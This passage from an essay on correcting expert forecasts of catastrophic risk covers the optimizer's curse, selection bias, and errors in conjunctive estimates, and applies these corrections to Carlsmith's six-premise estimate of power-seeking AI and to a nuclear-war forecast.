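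The simulation's definition of an unbiased error also matters. Overestimating by a factor of 100 is as likely as underestimating by the same factor, but overestimates raise an ordinary average far more than underestimates lower it. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the average multiplier is e^((2 ln 10)²/2), or about 40,000, before any ranking. Capping estimates at 100 per cent reduces this to about 8,000 for a threat with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

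Smith and Winkler's result, by contrast, assumes that estimates are right on average. To meet that condition without the cap, every estimate in the simulation would have to be divided by 40,000. The ranking would stay the same, but the median overestimate of the top threat would fall from a factor of 60,000 to about 1.5. That isn't realistic either, because most of the experts' estimates would then be far too low. But it shows that the factor of 60,000 depends on an assumption about how experts err, as well as on the ranking.

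The evidence for errors of two orders of magnitude is the disagreement in surveys, where answers to some questions differ by 11 orders of magnitude. But disagreement is a poor measure of error. If 80 people make independent errors of two orders of magnitude, the median of their answers will typically be wrong by only about 0.3 orders, or a factor of two. If all 80 rely on the same false assumption, however, they could agree closely and all be wrong by a factor of 1,000. As titotal acknowledges, the true errors could be larger than the disagreements.

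### Objections to the correction

According to titotal, it can be reasonable to lower an estimate by several orders of magnitude without learning anything new about the threat, because coming top of an uncertain ranking is itself evidence of an overestimate, and sensible bidders at auctions already allow for this. Discussion among experts might remove some of the error, but if an estimate is 50,000 times too high, reducing it by a factor of 100 still leaves it 500 times too high.

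Different groups also tend to put the same few threats at the top, which independent random errors wouldn't produce. To explain this, titotal suggests that the groups influenced one another. On this account, early writers such as Yudkowsky overestimated the risk from AI, and the error spread through the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. A commenter called this an extraordinary claim, since researchers with different backgrounds, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several Chinese academics, had also come to worry about AI. The commenter thought arguments and recent progress had persuaded them. If that is right, their estimates are partly independent and the error in the combined estimate is smaller. The simulation can't settle this, because it contains no arguments or evidence about any particular threat.

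Another commenter asked what the correction would mean in practice. Cutting an AI risk estimate from 10 per cent to almost nothing implies some belief about the world, perhaps that human-level AI is extremely hard to build. Being nearly certain of that would also require evidence.

Some forecasters may already have lowered their own estimates, as Hellman did. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, divides its estimate of the benefits of deworming by about eight because the estimate depends heavily on a single trial. Titotal found no similar adjustment in published estimates of existential risk, but someone whose first guess was 20 per cent might have lowered it to 5 per cent out of modesty before publishing.

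### How far to shrink an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The calculation is simplest with base-10 logarithms, so that 10 per cent is −1 and 1 in 100,000 is −5:

corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = (spread of true risks)² ÷ [(spread of true risks)² + (size of error)²]

Suppose an analyst thinks that threats of this kind typically have a probability of 1 in 100,000, with a spread of one order of magnitude. An expert estimates the probability of one of them at 10 per cent. If the expert's error is also one order of magnitude, w is 0.5 and the base-10 logarithm of the corrected estimate is −5 + 0.5 × 4 = −3, or 0.1 per cent. If the error is half an order of magnitude, w is 0.8 and the logarithm is −1.8, or 1.6 per cent.

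The table shows how the result changes with the prior. Spreads and errors are again in orders of magnitude.

| Typical risk in the prior | Spread of true risks | Size of error | 10 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.006 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 per cent |
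| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 4 per cent |

On titotal's assumptions, 10 per cent would become less than one in a million.

The formula doesn't include the number of threats, so if the prior and the size of the error are right and the errors are independent, the corrected estimate is the same whether the expert considered one threat or a hundred. The curse therefore applies even to people who never ranked anything, though some of them say they are exempt for that reason. An unusually high estimate is more likely to contain an upward error even if it is the only one the expert made.

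Companies can check this kind of correction against their own results. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describes a version that reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. A company that runs many trials can repeat some of them to measure the error and then estimate how much the true effects differ.

Nobody can do that for extinction risks. Suppose the estimates for many threats have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The published estimates would look the same whether that spread came mostly from real differences between the threats or mostly from error. If real differences account for nine-tenths of the variance (the standard deviation squared), w is 0.9, and with a prior of 1 in 100,000, a 10 per cent estimate becomes 4 per cent. If error accounts for nine-tenths, w is 0.1 and the same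 estimate becomes 0.0025 per cent.

Choosing the prior also means deciding which threats belong together. One of titotal's critics said it makes sense to expect a new health charity to resemble existing ones, but doubted that anyone has a similar expectation covering every kind of cause. The nuclear panel's question has closer comparisons than most, because the record of quiet years gives a rough prior. If the analyst trusts Jeffreys's 11 per cent and the panel's 5 per cent equally, shrinkage raises the panel's estimate to about 7 per cent.

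The panel also had only one catastrophe to judge, nuclear war, which governments and researchers have worried about since 1945. Titotal concedes that concern about nuclear war is harder to explain as an early mistake that spread than concern about AI is.

### Who becomes an expert

Selection can also affect who gives estimates. Someone who already thinks a disaster is likely has more reason to spend a career studying it, and someone who decides the danger is small may move to another subject. A survey of specialists would then find a high estimate even if nobody had changed their mind while studying the danger.

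AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looks for this effect in predictions of when AI will reach human level. Researchers working on human-level AI gave median dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, though those samples were small. AI Impacts argues that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups. It also acknowledges that the specialists might know more, which would produce the same gap.

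The XPT found a similar gap. Its AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent for extinction caused by AI, while its superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. The groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, as 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of its superforecasters.

Mild selection could explain a gap of that size. Suppose that people's first impressions of the risk have a median of 0.38 per cent and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If only the more worried 37 per cent became experts, the experts' median would be 3 per cent, even if they learned nothing afterwards. This calculation shows only that selection could be large enough to explain the gap. The superforecasters may be a selected group too. Some generalist forecasters may have become convinced that AI was dangerous and left to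 work on it, which would lower the median among those who stayed.

### Who answers the survey

Surveys can add further selection if worried people are more likely to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 15 per cent of the AI researchers they contacted answered their large 2023 survey. To limit this risk, they paid participants, which raised the response rate, and gave few hints about the subject beforehand. They found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and saw no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. Only about 10 per cent of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of AI that surpasses humans, so the sample doesn't seem to consist mainly of people with a cause to promote.

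Those checks can't show what the 85 per cent who didn't answer think. Of those who did, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 23 per cent of the whole field. Selection on that scale would matter, but a sizeable minority of researchers would still hold that view.

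Grace and colleagues also found that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. People who are already worried may spend more time thinking about the subject, but the thinking may also have given them good reasons to worry. If so, correcting for selection would be a mistake, because it would remove what the experts had learned. A doctor who specialises in a disease may consider it more dangerous than the public does, but that alone is not a reason to lower the doctor's estimate.

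Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording people's estimates before they enter a field and again several years later. They could also pay randomly chosen people to study the question. The XPT's discussions changed few minds, but they lasted only four months, much less than a career.

For the nuclear panel, selection could plausibly account for at most the gap between the experts' 5 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent. Halving the experts' figure would attribute about 43 per cent of that gap, on a logarithmic scale, to selection and the rest to knowledge or other differences. The panel's results can't show whether that share is right. It would help to compare experts who chose to study nuclear war with people who were assigned to work on it, such as military officers in nuclear forces. If the officers also said 5 per cent, the analyst would have little reason to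 lower the estimate to correct for selection.

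## Errors that come from splitting an estimate into steps

The corrections so far treat the estimate as a single number. Forecasters often build that number by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, as Grilo did for extinction from nuclear war. They can make errors when listing the steps, judging their probabilities or combining them.

### The chain rule

The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen:

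P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose nuclear powers have a severe crisis before 2045 in 400 of 1,000 possible futures. In 100 of those 400, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and in 50 of those 100 the war kills more than 10 million people. The probabilities of the steps are 40, 25 and 50 per cent, and multiplying them gives 5 per cent, which matches the 50 futures in 1,000. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability after the first is a share of only the futures in which the previous step happened.

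But experts must estimate each step's probability assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. In this example, the overall chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon is 10 per cent, and the overall chance of a war that kills 10 million is 5 per cent. Multiplying 40, 10 and 5 per cent would give 0.2 per cent, which is 25 times too low. The product also covers only one route to disaster. If a false alarm starts a nuclear war without a crisis in 10 more futures, the total is 6 per cent.

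Engineers have made the same mistake with safety systems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. If each system had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, someone who assumed the failures were independent would put the chance of losing all five at 1 in 10 billion.

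### Combining probabilities by intuition

People make a different mistake when they combine probabilities in their heads. Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) asked people to choose between bets, which Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1974) illustrates with coloured marbles. One bet paid out for drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another required seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, a 48 per cent chance. A third required at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10 per cent red, a 52 per cent chance. In both seven-draw bets, the marble was put back each time. Most people preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to "at least one", so they picked the less likely bet both times.

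Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people anchor on the chance of a single draw, 90 or 10 per cent, and stay too close to it. People therefore overestimate the chance that everything on a list happens and underestimate the chance that at least one thing does.

*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) measured the first error with spinners, discs with a black sector and a rotating arrow. Volunteers, mostly students, saw three spinners and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. The table also includes results that Fischhoff cites from Bar-Hillel and from a 1971 study by Cohen, Chesnick and Haran.

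| Chance of each event | True chance of all three | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel | Fischhoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 30 per cent | – | 34 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 11 per cent | 15 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 12.5 per cent | 0.2 per cent | – | – | 8 per cent |

The probability that three events all happen can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, but only 22 per cent of Fischhoff's participants kept to this limit every time. Even those who mostly kept to it put the last combination at about 2 per cent, ten times the correct figure. The results were similar when the spinners stood for a leak from a landfill, exposure to the chemicals and illness, and it made no difference whether the person at risk was the participant or a stranger.

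Participants made the opposite error when they judged 12 separate spinners. They put the chance that at least one would stop on black at 67 per cent, but their own estimates for the individual spinners implied 99.6 per cent.

Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at judging the chance that two events both happen. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had 29 students learn the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching draws from them. The students overestimated the chance of a given pair of marbles by 18 percentage points on average, and by 17 points after watching twice as many draws. Most of them seemed to average the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one, instead of multiplying them. If the lower figure gets 80 per cent of the weight, chances of 50 and 80 per cent average to 56 per cent, whereas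 multiplying them gives the correct answer of 40 per cent. Random variation in the students' answers doesn't seem to be the main cause, since those whose answers varied more were no more likely to rate a pair as more probable than the less likely of its two marbles.

The nuclear panel's experts estimated the whole event directly, so they could have made either error. An expert who pictures one story, in which a crisis leads to a first strike and then to all-out war, may estimate too high. Fischhoff's participants overstated a 12.5 per cent chance almost threefold and a 1.6 per cent chance eightfold, so an error like theirs would justify cutting the 5 per cent by more than half. But an expert who thinks of many separate ways a war could start may estimate too low. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, used both one-off and repeated events and concluded that people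 combine probabilities in several ways. This is another reason not to apply one correction to everybody.

### Missing branches and longer lists

An estimate also depends on which possibilities the forecaster lists. In a 1978 experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 93 people saw a diagram with six named causes of a car failing to start and a branch for "all other problems". Out of every 100 failures, they attributed 39 to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 8 to other problems. Another 29 people saw the diagram without those three causes. They should have put 47 failures under "other", but they put only 14 there.

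Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did a little better, but they put 22 failures under "other" when they should have put 44. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found that knowing a subject well reduces this error without removing it. In a further study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. The original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012), also found that a cause seemed more important when the diagram showed it as two branches.

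Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that an event usually seems more likely when its description lists specific cases. Later experiments found that listing atypical cases can make the event seem less likely.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They described a young woman with abdominal pain and asked half of the doctors to judge the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above". These doctors gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent.

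In another test, 52 experienced doctors read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, which add up to 164 per cent. Each average was also higher than the frequency in published studies. But when two groups of medical students each judged one of only two outcomes, leaving hospital alive or dying there, their averages added up to 99 per cent.

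The nuclear panel's question also had just two answers, catastrophe or no catastrophe, so support theory gives the analyst little reason to lower the 5 per cent. It gives more reason to distrust a total that comes from adding separate estimates for many kinds of catastrophe.

### Nate Silver's six stages

A calculator removes the errors people make when they combine probabilities by intuition, but the probabilities they enter may still be wrong. In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each, which makes the chance of passing all six at most about 1.6 per cent.

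By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. On Silver's figures, he had a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75 per cent. He won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate a general error. A forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities.

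Yudkowsky's main complaint is that forecasters don't properly take the earlier stages into account when estimating the later ones. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80 per cent chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 20 per cent chance. Before the race, his chance of passing any given stage is 50 per cent. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so his chance of passing the second is 68 per cent, and if he keeps passing, his chance at the sixth is 80 per cent. Multiplying the six chances gives 13 per cent, eight times Silver's figure. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two stages is 64 per cent, which is much closer to the markets' estimate than to the 25 per cent obtained by multiplying two 50 per cent chances.

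Surviving the early stages also made the later ones easier for Trump. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* points out that by January 2016 he had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to work in his favour. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should allow for earlier successes rarely do so enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

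He also thinks that people avoid giving very high probabilities. The markets' 74 per cent at the time implied about 90 per cent for one of the remaining stages and 80 per cent for the other, which would have sounded overconfident from a pundit. If ten steps each have a true chance of 95 per cent, the chance of all ten is 60 per cent, but a forecaster who says 80 per cent for each gets 11 per cent. If instead the events a forecaster rates at 95 per cent happen only 90 per cent of the time, as in the IARPA tournament, the true chance of all ten is 35 per cent, and the stated product of 60 is too high.

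Forecasters may also miss other routes to the same result. For example, Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so he didn't have to pass the sixth stage in Silver's estimate. Yudkowsky thought this kind of mistake mattered little in Silver's case.

One nomination can't show that 2 per cent was wrong, and both Yudkowsky and Arbital accept that a low early estimate may have been reasonable. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that within months Silver had replaced it with odds "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent", and that he later admitted he had "basically got the Republican race wrong".

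### When splitting helps

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, that he knew of no other plausible route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He conceded that it is hard to imagine those earlier successes vividly enough. He also said that his first version, which he later corrected, had so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

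A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how hard it is to estimate the probability of each of about 30 steps on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. On Kaufman's figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3 per cent chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely.

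Kaufman's best evidence that splitting works comes from business. Companies predict how many people will buy a product by estimating what share gets through each step, which he says works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can count the people who reach each step and see how many continue, so its figures are already conditional on the earlier steps. Forecasters of nuclear war have no such counts, so they have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

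Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters on the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA tournament, used staged estimates all the time. That suggests forecasters can use the method and still be accurate, though it doesn't show that the method made them more accurate.

In Fischhoff's experiment, participants judged a small probability more accurately when they saw it on one spinner than when they had to combine three, so he advises against explaining a small risk as a series of more likely events. But participants estimated single spinners fairly accurately and could have multiplied those estimates. Someone who estimated each 12.5 per cent spinner at 15 per cent would have got 0.3 per cent for all three, close to the true 0.2 per cent and far below the 8 per cent that people gave by intuition. Nilsson and colleagues likewise found that people overestimated less when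 they could see the separate probabilities while combining them. Splitting therefore helps when the steps are easier to judge than the whole, which is true of spinners but often uncertain for catastrophes.

### Steps to disaster and steps to safety

The opposite error to the multiple-stage fallacy is to list many alternative routes to disaster and give each a small probability that is still too high. Twenty independent routes at 2 per cent each give a 33 per cent chance that at least one leads to disaster. If the right figure for each is 0.2 per cent, the total is only 4 per cent. A forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent will reach at least 63 per cent with a list of 100 independent routes. Treating routes as independent when they overlap also inflates the total. If the twenty 2 per cent routes all depend on the same breakdown in relations between two countries, the total could be as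 low as 2 per cent.

The same forecaster can make either error about the same event, depending on the question. Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of 5 per cent. One can ask the forecaster about the steps that must all happen to cause it, or about the conditions that must all hold to prevent it. The table assumes that the forecaster's answers are too close to 50 per cent, with log-odds half their correct size. Accurate answers would give 5 per cent in every row.

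| What the forecaster judges | Accurate answer for each | Forecaster's answer | Resulting chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps to disaster | 55 per cent | 53 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Ten steps to disaster | 74 per cent | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Five conditions for safety | 99 per cent | 91 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Ten conditions for safety | 99.5 per cent | 93.4 per cent | 50 per cent |

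The error is much larger in the safety version, because a rare catastrophe requires every condition for safety to be almost certain, and few people would give 99.5 per cent for each of ten conditions. Splitting the route to disaster into five steps adds little error here, since the accurate answers are already near 50 per cent. Critics of Joseph Carlsmith's report on AI, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises, have argued that listing steps to disaster made its estimate too low. The table shows that listing conditions for safety could instead make an estimate of disaster far too high.

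### A checklist for an existing estimate

An analyst can look for these errors before deciding on a correction:

1. Find out whether the forecaster multiplied steps or judged the whole event. A direct judgement based on one detailed story is probably too high, and one about a system with many ways to fail is probably too low.
2. For each step, ask what would explain the success of all the earlier ones. If that explanation makes the step likelier and the forecaster ignored it, the product is too low. If it makes the step less likely, for example because a frightening crisis leads to an arms treaty, the product is too high.
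3. Suppose one step fails, and ask whether the catastrophe could still happen. Any other route adds to the total. Grilo's product, for instance, covered only extinction through famine.
4. Merge two neighbouring steps and ask for their joint probability. If the total changes a lot, it depends on how finely the forecaster divided the event.
5. In a list of alternative routes, look for the same small number again and again, such as 1 per cent. It may be the lowest number the forecaster was willing to write, in which case the total is too high. Check for routes that share a cause, too.
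6. Remove some named causes and ask again about "other". If that figure hardly rises, the forecaster is probably giving too little weight to whatever the original list left out.
7. Ask the forecaster to estimate the chance of safety in steps as well. The chances of safety and catastrophe must add up to 100 per cent. Asking for the chance of safety as a single number is a weaker test, because the medical students' answers added up to 99 per cent without any such check.

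## Correcting each step or the final number

An estimate can pass all those checks and still seem too high. If its author multiplied the probabilities of several steps, the analyst must choose whether to lower each probability or only the product. That choice can matter more than the size of the correction.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for them.

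The table shows Carlsmith's probabilities, in per cent, before and after each of two corrections. One halves the odds, and the other extremizes with b = 1.5.

| Premise | Stated | Odds halved | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 | 48.1 | 71.7 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 66.7 | 88.9 |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40 | 25.0 | 35.2 |
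| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 48.1 | 71.7 |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40 | 25.0 | 35.2 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 90.5 | 98.8 |
| Product of the six | 5.1 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Correcting the 5.1 per cent instead | – | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Halving the odds lowers the estimate whether the analyst corrects the premises or their product, but correcting the premises gives a result a third as large. Extremizing the premises raises the estimate, while extremizing the product cuts it to a quarter.

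Carlsmith treated these numbers as tentative and soon changed the total. In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 per cent without giving new probabilities for the premises. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* repeated that figure, but for the risk within Carlsmith's own lifetime. In November 2025, Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future, without specifying a date. The 5.1 per cent therefore no longer reflects Carlsmith's views, but it is the one total calculated from a probability for every premise.

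### Why the two corrections differ

Halving the odds multiplies a probability p by 1/(2 − p). That factor is close to a half for a very small p, 0.625 for 40 per cent and 0.95 for 95 per cent. The six factors in Carlsmith's argument multiply to 0.17, so halving the odds of every premise cuts the final probability to about a sixth of its original value. Halving the odds of the result alone gives 2.6 per cent, and the analyst would get the same figure by cutting the odds of each premise by only a quarter.

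The effect is easier to see with a plain multiplier. If the analyst multiplies each of n steps by c, the product changes by

c^n

Cutting the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises by a tenth multiplies the final probability by 0.9^6, or 0.53, which lowers it to 2.7 per cent. Halving each probability, instead of its odds, would divide the final probability by 64 and leave 0.08 per cent.

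Compounding affects bias much more than noise. Suppose each of six premises is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, many cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2^√6, or about 1.6. If all six premises are too high by a factor of 1.2, the product is three times too high. Carlsmith got totals from about 1 to 40 per cent by entering low or high values for the premises. Drawing each premise at random from a range of values gave a narrower spread, but Carlsmith warned that this missed some of the correlations between the premises.

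Extremizing works differently because it moves probabilities away from 50 per cent. Extremizing each of the six premises raises the four that are above 50 per cent and lowers the two at 40 per cent, and the product rises slightly as a result. Extremizing the product directly lowers it, because it is far below 50 per cent.

The number of premises also affects the result. Carlsmith also wrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. The next table shows the same corrections applied to both versions and to the 5.1 per cent figure. It adds b = 0.75, which roughly corrects the overconfidence at the top of the scale in the IARPA tournament.

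| Correction | Each of six premises | Each of three premises | The 5.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 per cent | 4.6 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| Odds halved | 0.9 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| b = 1.5 | 5.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| b = 0.75 | 4.5 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 10 per cent |

The two versions express nearly the same belief, held by the same person, but extremizing the premises raises the estimate in the longer version and halves it in the shorter one. If an analyst corrects every premise by the same rule, the result therefore depends partly on how the argument is divided into premises.

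Carlsmith restated the premises in terms of avoiding catastrophe, so that a 40 per cent chance of danger became a 60 per cent chance of safety. A correction on the log-odds scale gives the same total in both versions, because halving the odds of danger is the same as doubling the odds of safety. A plain multiplier gives different totals. Cutting a 95 per cent chance of danger by a tenth leaves 85.5 per cent, while raising the matching 5 per cent chance of safety by a tenth leaves a 94.5 per cent chance of danger.

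### Matching the correction to the evidence

A reasonable rule is to correct each bias at the level where researchers measured it. If they compared final estimates with outcomes, the correction applies to final estimates. If they found a bias in forecasts of one kind of event, the correction applies to the premise about that kind of event.

Whether to correct each step or the final number matters when the bias varies with the probability stated, as it did in the Weather Channel's forecasts, which were far too high at 20 per cent but sound from 40 to 90. If Carlsmith erred in the same way, his first five premises would need no correction. The sixth, at 95 per cent, is just outside the sound range. But an estimate of 5 per cent stated directly, without any premises, would need a large correction.

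Similarly, people who combine probabilities in their heads tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen. That could justify lowering a direct estimate such as the nuclear panel's, but Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities, so the 5.1 per cent doesn't contain this error.

Some evidence of bias applies to only one premise. Carlsmith based the 65 per cent for premise 1 partly on expert opinion about the speed of AI progress, and both the experts and the superforecasters in the XPT underestimated that progress. Raising premise 1 to 85 per cent would raise the total to 6.7 per cent. Even raising it to 100 per cent would bring the total only to 7.9 per cent, because the other five premises still have to hold.

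The severity effect also applies only to some premises. Premises 4 and 5 describe severe harm that people could still prevent, while premise 1 is about what engineers can build. Taking 3 percentage points off each of premises 4 and 5 lowers the product from 5.1 per cent to 4.5. Taking 3 points off the product itself would leave 2.1 per cent, but nobody has measured the severity effect on a product of six probabilities.

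Premise 6 is partly about values, since it depends on how bad it would be for humans to lose control permanently. A record of accurate forecasts doesn't show whether someone has judged that correctly, so no value of a or b from a tournament applies to Premise 6.

Other errors concern the whole estimate:

- **Missing routes.** A system might seize power even though nobody had strong incentives to build it, for example if someone built it out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Multiplying the premises by anything wouldn't account for them, because they happen when a premise is false.
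- **Selection.** Comparisons between AI experts and superforecasters show a gap in their final estimates. Spreading that gap over six premises would require knowing which ones selection had affected.
- **Framing.** Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that it asks how to avoid catastrophe when it should ask how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks this may have led Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers to estimates that are too low. One framing affects every premise, so the remedy is to estimate the whole again under the other framing.

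The next table applies the rule to Carlsmith's estimate. The 85 per cent and the 3 points are illustrations, not measured corrections.

| Reason | Where it applies | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | – | 5.1 per cent |
| AI progress underestimated | Premise 1 | 65 to 85 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| Severity effect | Premises 4 and 5 | 3 points off each | 5.9 per cent |
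| Missing routes | Total | Add 1.5 points | 7.4 per cent |

These changes partly cancel, and the estimate ends up higher than it began. Different assumptions could lower it. But an analyst who halved the odds of every premise would have reached 0.9 per cent, which assumes that Carlsmith overestimated all of them, including the premise about how soon engineers would build capable AI.

The rule is more useful for rejecting bad corrections than for finding good ones, because nobody has scored a large set of conditional forecasts like premise 5, which is about what would happen after AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. The small average overconfidence in the IARPA tournament is a reason to leave a 65 per cent premise almost unchanged only if people judge remote conditional events about as well as next season's elections.

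### Reasons to prefer one level

Correcting premises has the advantage that the analyst must name the belief that is wrong. Suppose someone halves the odds of Carlsmith's total, which lowers it to 2.6 per cent, but keeps his probabilities for every premise except the fifth. They would then have to lower premise 5 from 40 to about 21 per cent. That is a definite claim about whether people could recover control after a disaster, and others can dispute it. Carlsmith gave probabilities for the premises mainly to make this kind of disagreement easier.

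The probabilities experts give to premises also tend to be nearer the middle of the scale, where forecasters have better records. Some premises can be tested much sooner than the forecast of catastrophe. For example, we will know whether premise 1 is true long before we know whether premise 5 is.

On the other hand, an analyst may have good evidence about the total, such as a base rate for catastrophes, and none about its parts. Carlsmith's own worry that the argument describes "a very specific way things could go" applies to the total rather than to any particular premise, since stories of that type usually turn out wrong in ways nobody discussed. Correcting the total also gives the same answer whether the author used three premises or six, if both versions start from the same total.

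Correcting only the final number can hide an inconsistency. An analyst who publishes 2.6 per cent beside premises whose probabilities multiply to 5.1 per cent should explain the difference. The analyst could say that they accept each premise as stated but think arguments like this leave out ways of stopping the danger, though this means that some of the conditional probabilities are too high. An analyst who can't give such a reason is probably correcting the number only out of discomfort with the result.

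Using fewer premises doesn't avoid the problem. Carlsmith points out that a short argument, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

### Correcting twice

The most common mistake may be to correct for a bias that the author has already corrected for. Carlsmith's report describes his friends and colleagues as "*heavily* selected" for being worried about AI. It says the probabilities already make some allowance for this and for the general doubt about detailed stories, but it doesn't say how much.

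Suppose Carlsmith would have given 9.8 per cent but halved the odds to correct for selection, and so published 5.1 per cent. An analyst who halves the odds again for the same reason gets 2.6 per cent, which is too low even if the analyst is right about the size of the bias.

An analyst can also apply a correction twice, once to the premises and once to the total. Halving the odds of each of the six premises gives a total of 0.9 per cent, and halving the odds of that total gives 0.4 per cent. Each step might seem modest, but together they divide the original estimate by almost 12.

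The student and blogger Liam Robins has published a real example of stacked corrections. In June 2025, Robins estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins 2025). *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a follow-up a year later, gives the earlier figure as 3.38 per cent and explains how Robins reached it. Robins first multiplied the probabilities of a list of claims about AI and got 37.5 per cent, which seemed far too high. Robins then lowered it for three reasons: earlier prophecies of doom had failed, superforecasters gave much lower estimates, and AI developers and government officials did not seem alarmed.

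Together the three corrections divided the odds by 17, or by about 2.6 each on average. They also overlapped. A superforecaster who says 1 per cent has probably already allowed for the facts that the world hasn't ended before and that officials seem calm, so correcting for them separately counts them twice.

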